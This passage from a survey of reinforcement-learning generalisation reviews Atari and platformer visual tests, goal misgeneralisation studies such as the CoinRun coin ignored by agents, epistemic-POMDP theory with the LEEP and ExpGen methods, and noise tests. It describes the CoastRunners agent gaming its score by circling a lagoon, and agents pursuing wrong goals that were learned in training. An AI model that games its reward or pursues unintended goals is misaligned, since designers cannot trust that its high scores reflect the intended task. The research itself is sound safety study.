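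The results provide some evidence that not every change breaks a network. Recolouring the blocks in *Breakout* alters far more of the screen than recolouring the paddle and ball, but it harmed performance much less. Stopping the flying enemies in *Star Gunner* roughly quadrupled DQN's score and raised IMPALA's fivefold. These agents could handle an unfamiliar situation when the change did not interfere with the cues they relied on to play.

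Other results are harder to interpret. PPO saw the games in greyscale, so a colour change obvious to people may have left an object nearly invisible to the agent. Some simplifications also remove opportunities to score. Shooting enemies is a major source of points in *Seaquest*, so an agent that has learned to shoot well will score less when there are no enemies, even if it has not relied on a misleading cue. The formula above subtracts the score of random play in the new version but does not adjust for the highest score achievable there.

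In *Space Invaders*, moving the shields by just one unit reduced DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them by three reduced it to 475. It is unclear from these scores whether the agent used the shields as landmarks, memorised reactions to particular screens, or had a network that became unreliable on slightly different images.

#### Earlier interventions in *Amidar*

An earlier study, *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018), used controls that help with this problem. The researchers built their own version of the Atari game *Amidar*, in which the player walks along the lines of a grid and scores for each segment covered while avoiding five enemies. The enemies follow a timetable, so certain arrangements of the board can never arise in normal play. They created such arrangements by changing one thing at a time before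 the game began: removing enemies, moving one enemy along its path, adding a line segment, marking some segments as already covered, or moving the player's starting position.

An improved DQN trained on the normal game failed worst when segments were marked as covered or when it started in a new position. It mostly stood still, and it often lost the game without covering a single segment. In one example, marking just one segment as covered reduced its reward by a factor of ten, although the change left the level slightly closer to completion.

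Witty and colleagues also trained a separate control agent on each altered version to check whether it was harder to learn. The control agents reached 90% of the normal return with random starting positions, 94% with an added segment, 77% with segments already covered and 74% with a displaced enemy, so greater difficulty does not mainly explain the original agent's failures on those versions. With enemies removed, even the control agent reached only 14%, so a low score on that version is weak evidence about the original agent. HackAtari used human players to show that its variations were manageable, but a control agent has the advantage of seeing the same pixels and learning in the same way as the agent being tested.

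One of their measurements supports the reply about unfamiliar inputs. They compared activity in the network's last layer during the altered games with its activity in training, and the agent did worst on the boards where this activity differed most from training. The agent also consistently overestimated the reward it would earn on the altered boards, whereas its errors in normal play were small and balanced. Training with 50 random actions at the start of each episode nearly doubled the reward in all the altered versions, none of which appeared in training.

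If an agent scores worse on an easier version of a game, its policy depends on something the task does not require, which may be only the exact appearance of the right object. Identifying the specific cue takes a further test, such as making the opponent's paddle in *Pong* move independently of the ball while keeping both in view. The remedy depends on the cue. Removing the opponent's paddle from the inputs would fix a *Pong* agent that relies on it, but would not help a *Breakout* agent that cannot recognise a recoloured ball.

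### Changing one visual factor at a time

Many visual tests change several things at once. A new Procgen level, for instance, can have a different background, different objects and a different layout, so researchers cannot tell which change caused a lower score. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built a simple platform game in which experimenters can change each visual factor separately. The agent must run and jump a set distance to the right before time runs out. It receives reward for covering new ground and small penalties for jumping, standing still and using time.

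Each visual configuration ξ has a renderer O_ξ(o | s), which gives the probability of image o when the game is in state s. Combining the renderer with a policy that sees only the current image gives a policy over states:

π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) O_ξ(o | s)

The rules and rewards do not depend on ξ, so if the return changes when the renderer changes, the new images must have led the agent to choose different actions in the same states. Since each pair of training and test configurations differs in one factor, the experimenter also knows which factor was responsible.

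The benchmark contains 34 such pairs in six groups. Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO agents with convolutional networks ten times on each pair and recorded the best result on each configuration at any point in training. The table averages those results within each group.

| What changes | Pairs | Success in training configuration | Success in test configuration | Loss of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
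| Agent's appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% | 2.4% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 30.5% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 81% | 56% | 4.0% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 20.8% |
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 83% | 11% | 11.7% |
| Colour of the level | 1 | 86% | 32% | 4.0% |

Filters reduced the success rate from 83% to 11%. The agents usually failed to finish, but they kept running and jumping to the right and covered nearly as much ground as they did without filters. Measuring only distance would have made this weakness look minor.

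Changes of the same kind had very different effects. Agents trained against a plain black background lost 92% of their success rate when the background turned purple and 99% when it became random noise. Agents trained with three photographs as backgrounds showed no loss when tested on a new photograph. Adding characters drawn from 27 different designs had no effect on an agent that looked like a skeleton. Adding seven shapes identical to the agent reduced its success rate by 92%, probably because it could no longer tell which shape it controlled.

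These failures are also relevant to the dispute over HackAtari. A plain black background carries no information about the agent's progress, so the agent cannot have been using it as a cue the way the *Sonic* agents used the timer. It failed when the background was purple because training had not taught the network to ignore the background. A brightness filter absent from training reduced the success rate by 96% for the same reason. A purely visual change can therefore cause a severe drop in performance without a misleading cue. However, the extra characters did no harm, so unfamiliar images do not always cause failure.

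The averages do not estimate how often visual changes would break an agent in use, because Cherepanov and colleagues chose the 34 pairs after a pilot study to include both mild and severe failures. Taking the best test result from any point in training makes the agents look better than they would in use, because a developer who cannot see the test configuration would not know when to stop training.

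*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to simulated robots. Agents were trained on clean images and tested with seven kinds of visual distraction, including changes in background, lighting and camera position. Six tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which agents control simple simulated bodies, and four were robot-arm tasks from Robosuite. The paper focused on agents that plan using a learned model of how the environment will change. A distracting image can make such an agent misjudge the current state, and the error grows with each step it plans ahead.

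The method trains the model on both ordinary and heavily altered images and requires its predictions from the two to match. The table gives average test returns across all tasks and distractions for TD-MPC2 (the planning agent the method builds on), SRM (the best earlier method in the comparison) and the new method.

| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | SRM | VIGOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite | 599 | 752 | 778 |
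| Robosuite | 40 | 92 | 132 |

An agent trained only on heavily altered images, with no ordinary ones for comparison, achieved just 48% of VIGOR's performance on the Control Suite. Park and colleagues attributed the improvement to matching predictions, because other kinds of image alteration worked about as well as the one they had chosen.

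## Pursuit of the wrong goal

Witty and colleagues' *Amidar* agent mostly stood still on unfamiliar boards, so its skills failed as well as its score. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the task its designers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this.

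Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns little of the training reward in a new environment because it still acts competently but appears to be maximising a different reward. The two rewards must have favoured much the same behaviour in training, or the agent would not have scored well there. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) adds the condition that the agent could do the intended task in the new environment after a little further tuning. Its definition does not require the network to represent a goal.

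If the agent can no longer act sensibly, this is a capability failure. In a conference presentation, Langosco and colleagues gave the example of a game-playing agent that receives images with altered contrast.

A misspecified reward causes a different problem from goal misgeneralisation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a well-known case from the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Researchers rewarded an agent for its in-game score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and averaged 20% more points than human players. It scored well on a reward that didn't capture what the researchers wanted, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the reward is right and the agent scores badly on it once the situation changes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can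 happen to the same agent if designers specify a goal imperfectly and the agent then generalises badly from it.

### The moved coin

In CoinRun, which Cobbe and colleagues built to measure overfitting to levels, the player starts at the far left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is at the far right in the test levels too, so an ordinary test on unseen levels cannot distinguish an agent that learned to reach the coin from one that learned to reach the end of the level.

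Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin, which also ended the episode. They then tested the agents, with no further training, on levels where the coin lay at a random accessible point. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. To estimate how often, the researchers measured how frequently an agent would have touched an invisible coin. The agents missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicted, so the coin had some influence on them. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further.

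It was still unclear whether the agents were heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. By contrast, the network's critic, a second output that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates beside the wall, and the presence of a coin did not significantly change them.

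Two other groups reproduced the main result. Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm, a network with memory and a pool of almost 100 million training levels. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it mostly collected coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested an agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a crude rule that picks at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right, which collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues were presenting a proprietary remedy, so they had a reason to emphasise the standard agent's weakness, but their result agrees with the other two.

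### What varied and what stayed fixed

CoinRun's generator changed the layout and obstacles from level to level but always put the coin at the end. An environment can therefore vary widely and still hold constant the one feature that must vary for the agent to learn the intended goal. The table gives other examples, the first three from Langosco and colleagues and the last two from Shah and colleagues.

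| Task | Fixed in training | Changed in the test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese in a maze | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Goes to the top right corner |
| Reach a yellow line in a maze | Goal is both yellow and a line | A yellow gem and a red line | Goes to the gem in 89% of trials |
| Use keys to open chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the last chest |
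| Collect apples and avoid monsters | Episodes of 25 steps, with monsters almost always present | Episodes of 200 steps | Still collects many shields after the monsters are gone |
| Evaluate sums, asking for unknown values | Two unknowns in every example | No unknowns | Asks for a number it already has |

In the third task, only opening a chest earns reward, and each chest uses up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was sensible. In the test, half the keys were useless, yet the agent went out of its way to get them. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

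The last task used a language model, Gopher, without reinforcement learning. Its prompt contained ten worked examples. When given 6 + 2 to evaluate, Gopher first generated a question about what 6 was.

Agents need more variation in training for some tasks than for others. In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues' agent could find the coin anywhere in a test level after training with it placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

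Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few informative levels may not be enough. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the wrong goal call for different behaviour. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each of these, so

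R(π_wrong, C_train) ≥ R(π_best, C_train) − α

Training rarely finds exactly the best policy. If it stops within ε of the best return and α is no larger than ε, it can end with the policy that pursues the wrong goal.

They tested this in three simple grid worlds. In versions of the cheese maze and of keys and chests, agents trained on a fixed mix of levels pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. In a third world, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% figure from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule, and it may not be the minimum even for CoinRun, since Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share above zero. Training that favoured the levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return usually reduced the share of goal-separating levels needed.

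### Goals and shortcuts

A wrong goal of this kind is also a shortcut, like policy B's walk to the red tile, so the word "goal" may not add anything. Shah and colleagues count an image classifier that detects snow instead of wolves as a case of goal misgeneralisation, but "responds to the wrong feature" describes that classifier just as well.

A closer study of the yellow-line maze supports this doubt. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that shrinking the original agent's images had made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained more than 1,000 agents in several versions of it. Most agents trained on a yellow line still chose a yellow gem over a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line.

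The likely reason is that the network receives the red, green and blue parts of an image separately, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. A green line looked much like the original to an agent that had learned to find the line in the green channel. Agents trained identically except for the random seed came to rely on different channels. In mazes with plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line. The apparent goal of reaching yellow objects was largely the result of an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

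Researchers usually treat a claim about an agent's goal as a prediction about its behaviour in new situations. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two perfect players of noughts and crosses, one that searches ahead for winning moves and one that looks up each move in a table. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The searching player adapts and the other does not, so only the first behaves as though it is trying to win. Similarly, Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation as learning a shortcut reward function rather than a shortcut policy.

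Langosco and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. Given a record τ of an agent's movements, they compare two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_r p(τ | r) η(r)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

p_agent is an average over the rewards r that the agent might be pursuing. It is compared with an average over "devices" d, which are fixed rules for reacting to what is in front of the agent. The weights η are set in advance. If p_agent is larger and the agent earns little reward, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation.

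In one test, researchers calculated the probability that scripted movements in a small grid came from a goal-directed agent. It was 99.99% for paths that led straight to the goal's old position and 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the CoinRun result depends on interpreting what the agent did.

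#### Do goals predict behaviour?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested the prediction on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in ever-changing mazes. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. In the test, each agent faced all 276 pairs that the researchers could form from 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. If an agent has a coherent goal, a single score for each object should predict its choices:

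P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted in 90% of cases which object the agent would reach first more often. Nothing in training had required the agents' choices to be consistent in this way. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. A simple model that used only an agent's training history could predict the choices of agents trained in two stages, even when fitted only to agents trained in one.

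These agents generalised more by shape than by colour, the opposite of the original yellow-line result. Brown and Young trained each agent from only one random seed, and the seed greatly affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, so the results are better evidence about agents in general than about any one of them.

An agent may also have more than one goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-maze networks, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in a 5×5 area at the top right. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged, and it reached the cheese in 71% of them. For the same walking distance, it was more likely to reach the cheese when the straight-line distance was shorter. Eleven of the network's channels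 tracked the cheese's position, and changing a single value in one of them often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. The network therefore represented the intended goal, but whether it acted on that goal depended on the maze.

#### Different kinds of harm

Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. CoinRun cannot test this claim because an agent that gets stuck and one that runs past the coin both earn zero.

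In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent scored worse when it skilfully pursued the wrong goal than when it got stuck. Another team had trained the agent to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often led the way. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, and an agent that does nothing in this environment usually scores about 0 or 1. When they replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed it skilfully and scored far worse than random movement, even though it could observe each penalty as it happened. Incompetence can also cause serious accidents, but here the agent scored so low because it was good at following its partner.

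The two failures can also call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using one model of how the world changes and another of what is rewarded. Improving the first model would normally make the agent more competent, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will only pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Other remedies help with both failures. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set themselves intermediate targets and estimate whether they can reach them. Improving those estimates made the agents more competent and less likely to pursue targets they should have rejected.

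## Why a few environments do not settle the best policy

The agents described so far learned something other than the intended task. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), argue that training on a few contexts causes trouble even for an agent without that fault. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A limited set of training contexts does not show exactly how the environment behaves in all the others. Many different environments would have produced the same training experience.
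2. In a new context, the agent therefore does not know which of these environments it is in.
3. This missing fact affects the results of the agent's actions and stays the same for the whole episode, so it acts like a hidden part of the state in a partially observable MDP (POMDP).
4. When something is hidden, the best policy can differ from the policy that would be best in any one of the possible environments. Standard training assumes that nothing is hidden, so it can produce a policy that is perfect in the training contexts and poor in new ones.

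The argument applies even when the training and test contexts come from the same distribution. In that case, a supervised learner with a suitable network usually generalises if it fits its training data well.

### The zookeeper robot

Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the habitat windows, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that marks the otter enclosure. The robot can learn to read the maps of its few training zoos perfectly, so training favours map-reading over peeking.

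In a new zoo, the robot may misread the map. Map-reading is the better choice only if the robot reads more than 95% of new maps correctly. If it reads 80% correctly, the policy it learned in training fails four times as often as peeking.

The map is accurate in every zoo, so it is not a shortcut. It also makes the task fully observable, since a robot that could read any map would need no other information. Peeking is the best policy only because the robot is uncertain which way of reading maps is correct.

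### The epistemic POMDP

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. Ghosh and colleagues express it as a POMDP. A prior P(M) gives the probability of each possible environment M before training, and Bayes' rule combines it with the evidence D from the training contexts to give a posterior P(M | D). Each M is a contextual MDP that covers every context. In the zoo example, it would include one complete rule linking maps to otter enclosures.

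Each episode of the epistemic POMDP starts by drawing an environment M from P(M | D) and a starting state from M. The agent then acts in M until the episode ends. The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s. It sees the context, such as the map, but not how the environment behaves in that context.

Write J_M(π) for the expected discounted return of policy π in environment M, and J_po(π) for its expected return in the epistemic POMDP. Proposition 5.1 of the paper states that

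J_po(π) = E_{M∼P(M)}[J_M(π) | D]

If the true environment is drawn from the prior, a policy's expected return at test time, given the training evidence, equals its return in the epistemic POMDP. The policy with the highest return in the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best choice for new contexts.

The equation follows almost directly from the definition, since the POMDP draws environments with the same probabilities that the expectation uses. It lets researchers apply known results about POMDPs to generalisation. The best policy in a POMDP generally needs memory, because earlier events in the episode give information about what is hidden. The best policy without memory may have to choose some actions at random.

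### Repeated guesses

An image-labelling game shows why memory matters. The agent sees an image and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and tries again with the same image. Suppose there are 10 labels and at most 10 guesses, and the agent's top-ranked label is correct for every training image and for 80% of new images.

A deterministic policy without memory always gives the same answer to the same image. If its first guess is wrong, so are the other nine:

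0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = −2

A policy with memory can eliminate labels that have already failed. If the other nine labels are equally likely, it makes between zero and eight further mistakes, or four on average:

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1 − 4) = −1

Both policies score 0 in training, where the first guess is always right, so the training reward cannot be used to choose between them. The zoo is a harder case because training favours the worse policy.

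Random guessing is a poor substitute for memory in this game. A policy without memory cannot tell its first guess from its fifth, so it has to randomise from the start. At best, it names the most likely label about 85% of the time and earns −1.97. If guesses were unlimited, repeating a wrong label would lose points forever, so the policy would have to randomise. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy without memory then chooses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability of being correct. In this example, it would name the most likely label 40% of the time and average −4, while elimination would still average −1.

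In a version of the game that used FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, a DQN agent learned to repeat one label for each image. One variant of the agent guessed at random after its first mistake, and another tried labels in order of confidence. All three performed equally well in training, but the original agent earned the lowest return on test images.

*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), a shorter account of the work, describes how the same thing can happen in a maze. An agent sees the whole maze but wrongly walks into a wall, then keeps making the same mistake and never reaches the goal.

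Adding randomness to every decision does not always solve this. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022), a thesis that includes the same research, gives the example of a path that forks repeatedly. The goal is at either the far left or the far right end, and the agent can return to the start. An agent that tries one end and then the other earns close to 1. A deterministic policy without memory always takes the same route and earns about one half. An agent that chooses at random at each fork rarely reaches either end if there are many forks. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this kind of general-purpose randomness can perform arbitrarily worse than the best policy. A good maze agent might act decisively in familiar mazes and explore only when it is unsure.

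### LEEP

Calculating the posterior exactly is impractical for games with image inputs, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble, a group of separately trained policies. Their method is called LEEP, short for Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP:

1. Draw four sets of levels from the training levels, with replacement, so that the sets overlap but differ. Each set stands in for one environment drawn from the posterior.
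2. Train one policy on each set with PPO, adding a penalty when it differs from the combined policy.
3. Combine the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action, then rescaling the results to add up to 1:

π(a | s) = max_i π_i(a | s) / Σ_b max_i π_i(b | s)

If all four policies choose "left" with probability 0.9 and "right" with probability 0.1, so does the combined policy. If one policy reverses those numbers, the highest probability for each direction is 0.9, so the combined policy chooses each half the time. An average would still choose "left" 70% of the time. LEEP therefore explores when even one policy differs strongly from the others. In the Maze game, taking the maximum worked better than averaging.

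Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games with the standard 200 training levels. The thesis reports these average test returns after 25 million training steps, including a version of PPO with a memory of the episode so far:

| Game | PPO | PPO with memory | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.11 | 5.25 | 6.53 |
| Heist | 2.84 | 2.83 | 3.73 |
| BigFish | 3.89 | 2.74 | 4.16 |
| Dodgeball | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.69 |

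LEEP's advantage was clearest in Maze. In BigFish and Dodgeball, the differences between LEEP and PPO were smaller than the variation between training runs, although LEEP pulled ahead in Dodgeball with longer training. With only 50 training mazes, PPO became worse on new mazes than the random policy it had started from, while LEEP avoided that decline. Larger ensembles also helped in Maze, where returns rose from 5.85 with two policies to 6.91 with eight.

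The improvement did not extend to most other games. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) compared LEEP with PPO on all 16 Procgen games, and LEEP scored higher only in Maze, Heist and BigFish. It scored 3.2 against PPO's 24.9 in StarPilot and 1.1 against 7.8 in Miner. It also did badly on the training levels of those two games, so the main problem was a failure to learn. LEEP divides among four policies the same number of environment steps that PPO uses to train one, which may slow learning, but doubling the training did not help in Miner.

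#### Exploring when the policies disagree

Zisselman and colleagues also used an ensemble but changed what the agent does when its policies disagree. Their method, ExpGen, trains ten PPO policies to earn the game's reward and one policy to explore. The exploring policy earns reward for reaching states unlike those it has visited in the episode. If enough of the ten policies agree, the agent takes the action they agree on. Otherwise it explores for a random number of steps, which may bring it to a state where they agree.

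Exploration generalised much better than seeking the goal. A policy trained to explore 200 mazes had a return only 1.7% lower on new mazes, compared with 38.8% lower for a policy trained to reach the goal. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that the game's reward leads to specific behaviour that is easy to memorise, whereas exploration is more varied.

| Method | Return on new mazes |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
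| PPO with memory | 5.4 |
| Ensemble, random actions when it disagrees | 6.2 |
| LEEP | 6.6 |
| ExpGen | 8.3 |

This is better evidence for Ghosh and colleagues' argument than LEEP's own results. The third and fifth methods in the table both use an ensemble to detect uncertainty, but gathering information when uncertain worked much better than acting at random. ExpGen also scored 7.4 in *Heist*, compared with PPO's 2.4.

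The results depend on tuning, since the number of policies that had to agree ranged from one to eight across games. In BigFish, ExpGen scored 6.0, while a method that trains the network to ignore irrelevant features scored 18.5, so uncertainty about how to act is probably not the main obstacle in that game. The agent must also be able to survive mistakes it makes while exploring, and Zisselman and colleagues warn against relying on exploration where one wrong action could cause a disaster.

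### Dependence on the prior

Proposition 5.1 assumes that the true environment is drawn from the prior. Nobody knows the correct prior for a real robot or website, and a wrong one can lead to the wrong policy. For example, if the zookeeper robot's prior implies that it will read 99% of new maps correctly, it will choose the map, even if its actual accuracy is 80% and it would do better to peek.

The prior matters most in a single static environment, where the training data doesn't show how contexts differ. LEEP has little information to use in this case because resampling from one level always returns that level, so the policies can disagree only because of chance differences in training.

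Assumptions about how environments vary can partly make up for having only a few of them. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) assumes that rewards and the effects of actions change smoothly with the context. Its method approximates both as linear around a training context, then uses these approximations to generate training data for nearby contexts. This suits gradual changes in a physical parameter, such as a robot's weight. Swapping two buttons, as in the grid example, is not a smooth change, so the approximation would not predict it.

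### How quickly more contexts help

Uncertainty should shrink as the agent trains on more contexts. In the guessing game, the advantage of elimination over repetition is 5 × (1 − p), where p is the accuracy of the first guess on new images. The advantage is 1 point at 80% accuracy and 0.05 at 99%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in their maze study, where the generalisation gap disappeared in the simplest mazes with 10,000 training levels.

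Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, studied how many training environments an agent needs in general. They considered a policy with memory that performs as well as possible on N environments drawn at random. Its regret is how much worse it does, on average, than the best policy for the full distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

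regret ≤ √(2 log(2K/δ) C²T² / N)

T is the number of steps, C is the largest possible cost per step, and K is the number of deterministic policies with memory. For a fixed task, quadrupling the number of environments halves the bound. But log K can grow exponentially with T, so long tasks may need a very large number of environments.

Tamar and colleagues prove that this exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. In their example, each environment is identified by a string of T binary digits. The agent very probably learns the digits along its path, but the correct final action depends on the whole string, so an agent that has not seen that string in training has no basis for choosing the action. For T = 20, even about a million training environments may leave the agent with substantial regret.

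This is a worst case, in which knowing the right action for one string does not help find the right action for another. Most tasks have more structure. Tamar and colleagues also show that penalising overly definite action choices can improve the guarantees when the environments share suitable structure, because the penalty limits how much any one training environment affects the policy.

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse one kind of structure, symmetry. In their example, a robot arm reaches for a target from different sides. Its shoulder can be at any angle around the target, but training covers only four positions, 90 degrees apart. The correct movement, relative to the arm, is the same at every angle. They measure how well the training rotations cover the full set with

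κ = max_g min_b ‖ψ(g) − ψ(b)‖

Here g is any possible rotation, b is a training rotation, and ψ turns each into a matrix, so κ is the largest distance from any possible rotation to its nearest training rotation. In two dimensions, four evenly spaced training rotations give κ ≈ 0.77 and eight give κ ≈ 0.39. A smaller κ gives a better guarantee on test performance.

The guarantee applies to ensembles of distilled policies, which are new networks trained to copy an existing agent's actions. The proof relies on infinitely large ensembles of infinitely wide networks, but in experiments, finite ensembles trained on varied data also generalised better than the original agent.

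This theory also supports ensembles and more varied data, but for a different reason from Ghosh and colleagues' theory. One policy is best at every angle, so the agent does not need to gather information or hedge between possible environments. The ensemble helps by approximating that policy more accurately. An ensemble's success on new levels therefore does not by itself show that hidden information was the problem.

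### Memory and pretraining

The best policy may need memory, but an agent given memory may not learn to use it well. The memory-equipped PPO agent in the thesis could identify its training level with more than 99% accuracy but did no better than ordinary PPO on new levels. Zisselman and colleagues trained another agent with memory on 128 mazes whose walls and goals were invisible. It reached the goal in 85% of the training mazes but did about as well as a random policy in new ones. It had learned to recognise each training maze from its own movements and then follow a memorised route.

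An agent that rarely makes mistakes in training gains little from learning to recover from them. Memory was more useful when the training objective required it, as in Maze, where the exploring policy had to keep finding places it had not yet visited.

Pretraining can also help by adding evidence from outside the training contexts. A robot that had already learned to read thousands of maps might read a new zoo's map correctly more than 95% of the time, and following the map would then be the right choice. Ghosh and colleagues' argument still applies to any remaining uncertainty. A language-model agent starts with extensive pretraining and can read the record of its current episode, so it may need fewer training environments than a network that starts from random weights. But the record will help only if the model has learned to change its approach when an action fails.

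## Tests that add noise

An agent can recover from a failed action only if it notices the failure and has something else to try. Researchers test this ability by adding noise. They distort what the agent sees, interfere with what it does, or give it faulty messages. They can learn different things from a test depending on where they add the noise.

### Where the noise enters

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split each step of a robot-control task into three parts:

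o_t = f(s_t) + ε_o

u_t = g(a_t) + ε_u

s_{t+1} = h(s_t, u_t) + ε_s

The sensors f turn the state s_t into an observation o_t, the motors g turn the chosen action a_t into a force u_t, and the physics h produces the next state. Each ε is a random error, drawn again at every step. In the helicopter-hovering task, for example, gusts are part of ε_s, while the steady wind changes h and is part of the setting.

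Language-model agents get much of their information as text from users and software tools. Errors in this text are a kind of observation noise, but an agent can do more about them than about a blurred image, because it can ask the user what a message meant, call the tool again or look for the same fact elsewhere.

| Noise in | Example | What a test can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
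| Observations | Errors in a robot's joint readings | Actions that depend on exact input values | A memorised action sequence, which ignores the input |
| Actions | Sticky actions | A memorised action sequence | Memorised reactions to each state |
| Transitions | A ghost that jumps across a maze | Poor responses to states off the usual path | Reliance on a cue that the noise leaves in place |
| User messages and tool results | A contradictory request or a truncated search result | Failure to check, ask or try again | Whether the training environment caused the failure |

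Policy A in the grid example would still score 1 if noise covered the whole screen, because its actions don't depend on the screen. A test with noisy observations would make Policy A look like the most robust of the four policies.

Action noise is a limited form of transition noise. If the environment replaces action a with action b with probability q(b | a), the transition probabilities become

P̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b q(b | a) P(s′ | s, b)

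Every outcome could then have come from some action. Transition noise in general can also produce outcomes that no action could, such as a ghost passing through a wall.

Noise usually also makes the task harder. Noisy readings carry less information, so even the best possible policy may score lower, and a lower score does not prove that the agent learned badly. Training a second agent under the same noise helps estimate how much of the loss is avoidable. Witty and colleagues used control agents similarly for altered *Amidar* boards.

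### Noisy readings in robot control

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on between 1 and 100 random seeds and added noise to the agents' observations only during testing. In one task, Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball at a box whose position depends on the seed. Returns are negative, so a score closer to zero is better. The table gives averages over 100 test seeds, rounded to whole points.

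| Training seeds | No noise | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −99 | −106 | −115 |
| 2 | −74 | −85 | −100 |
| 5 | −52 | −69 | −106 |
| 10 | −53 | −73 | −103 |
| 100 | −50 | −64 | −94 |

The agents trained on 100 seeds had the best scores at every noise level, but they lost 44 points to the strongest noise, compared with 16 for the agents trained on one seed. The single-seed agents already threw badly without noise, so their scores had less room to fall. Judging overfitting by the size of the drop would therefore wrongly rank the 100-seed agents as more overfitted.

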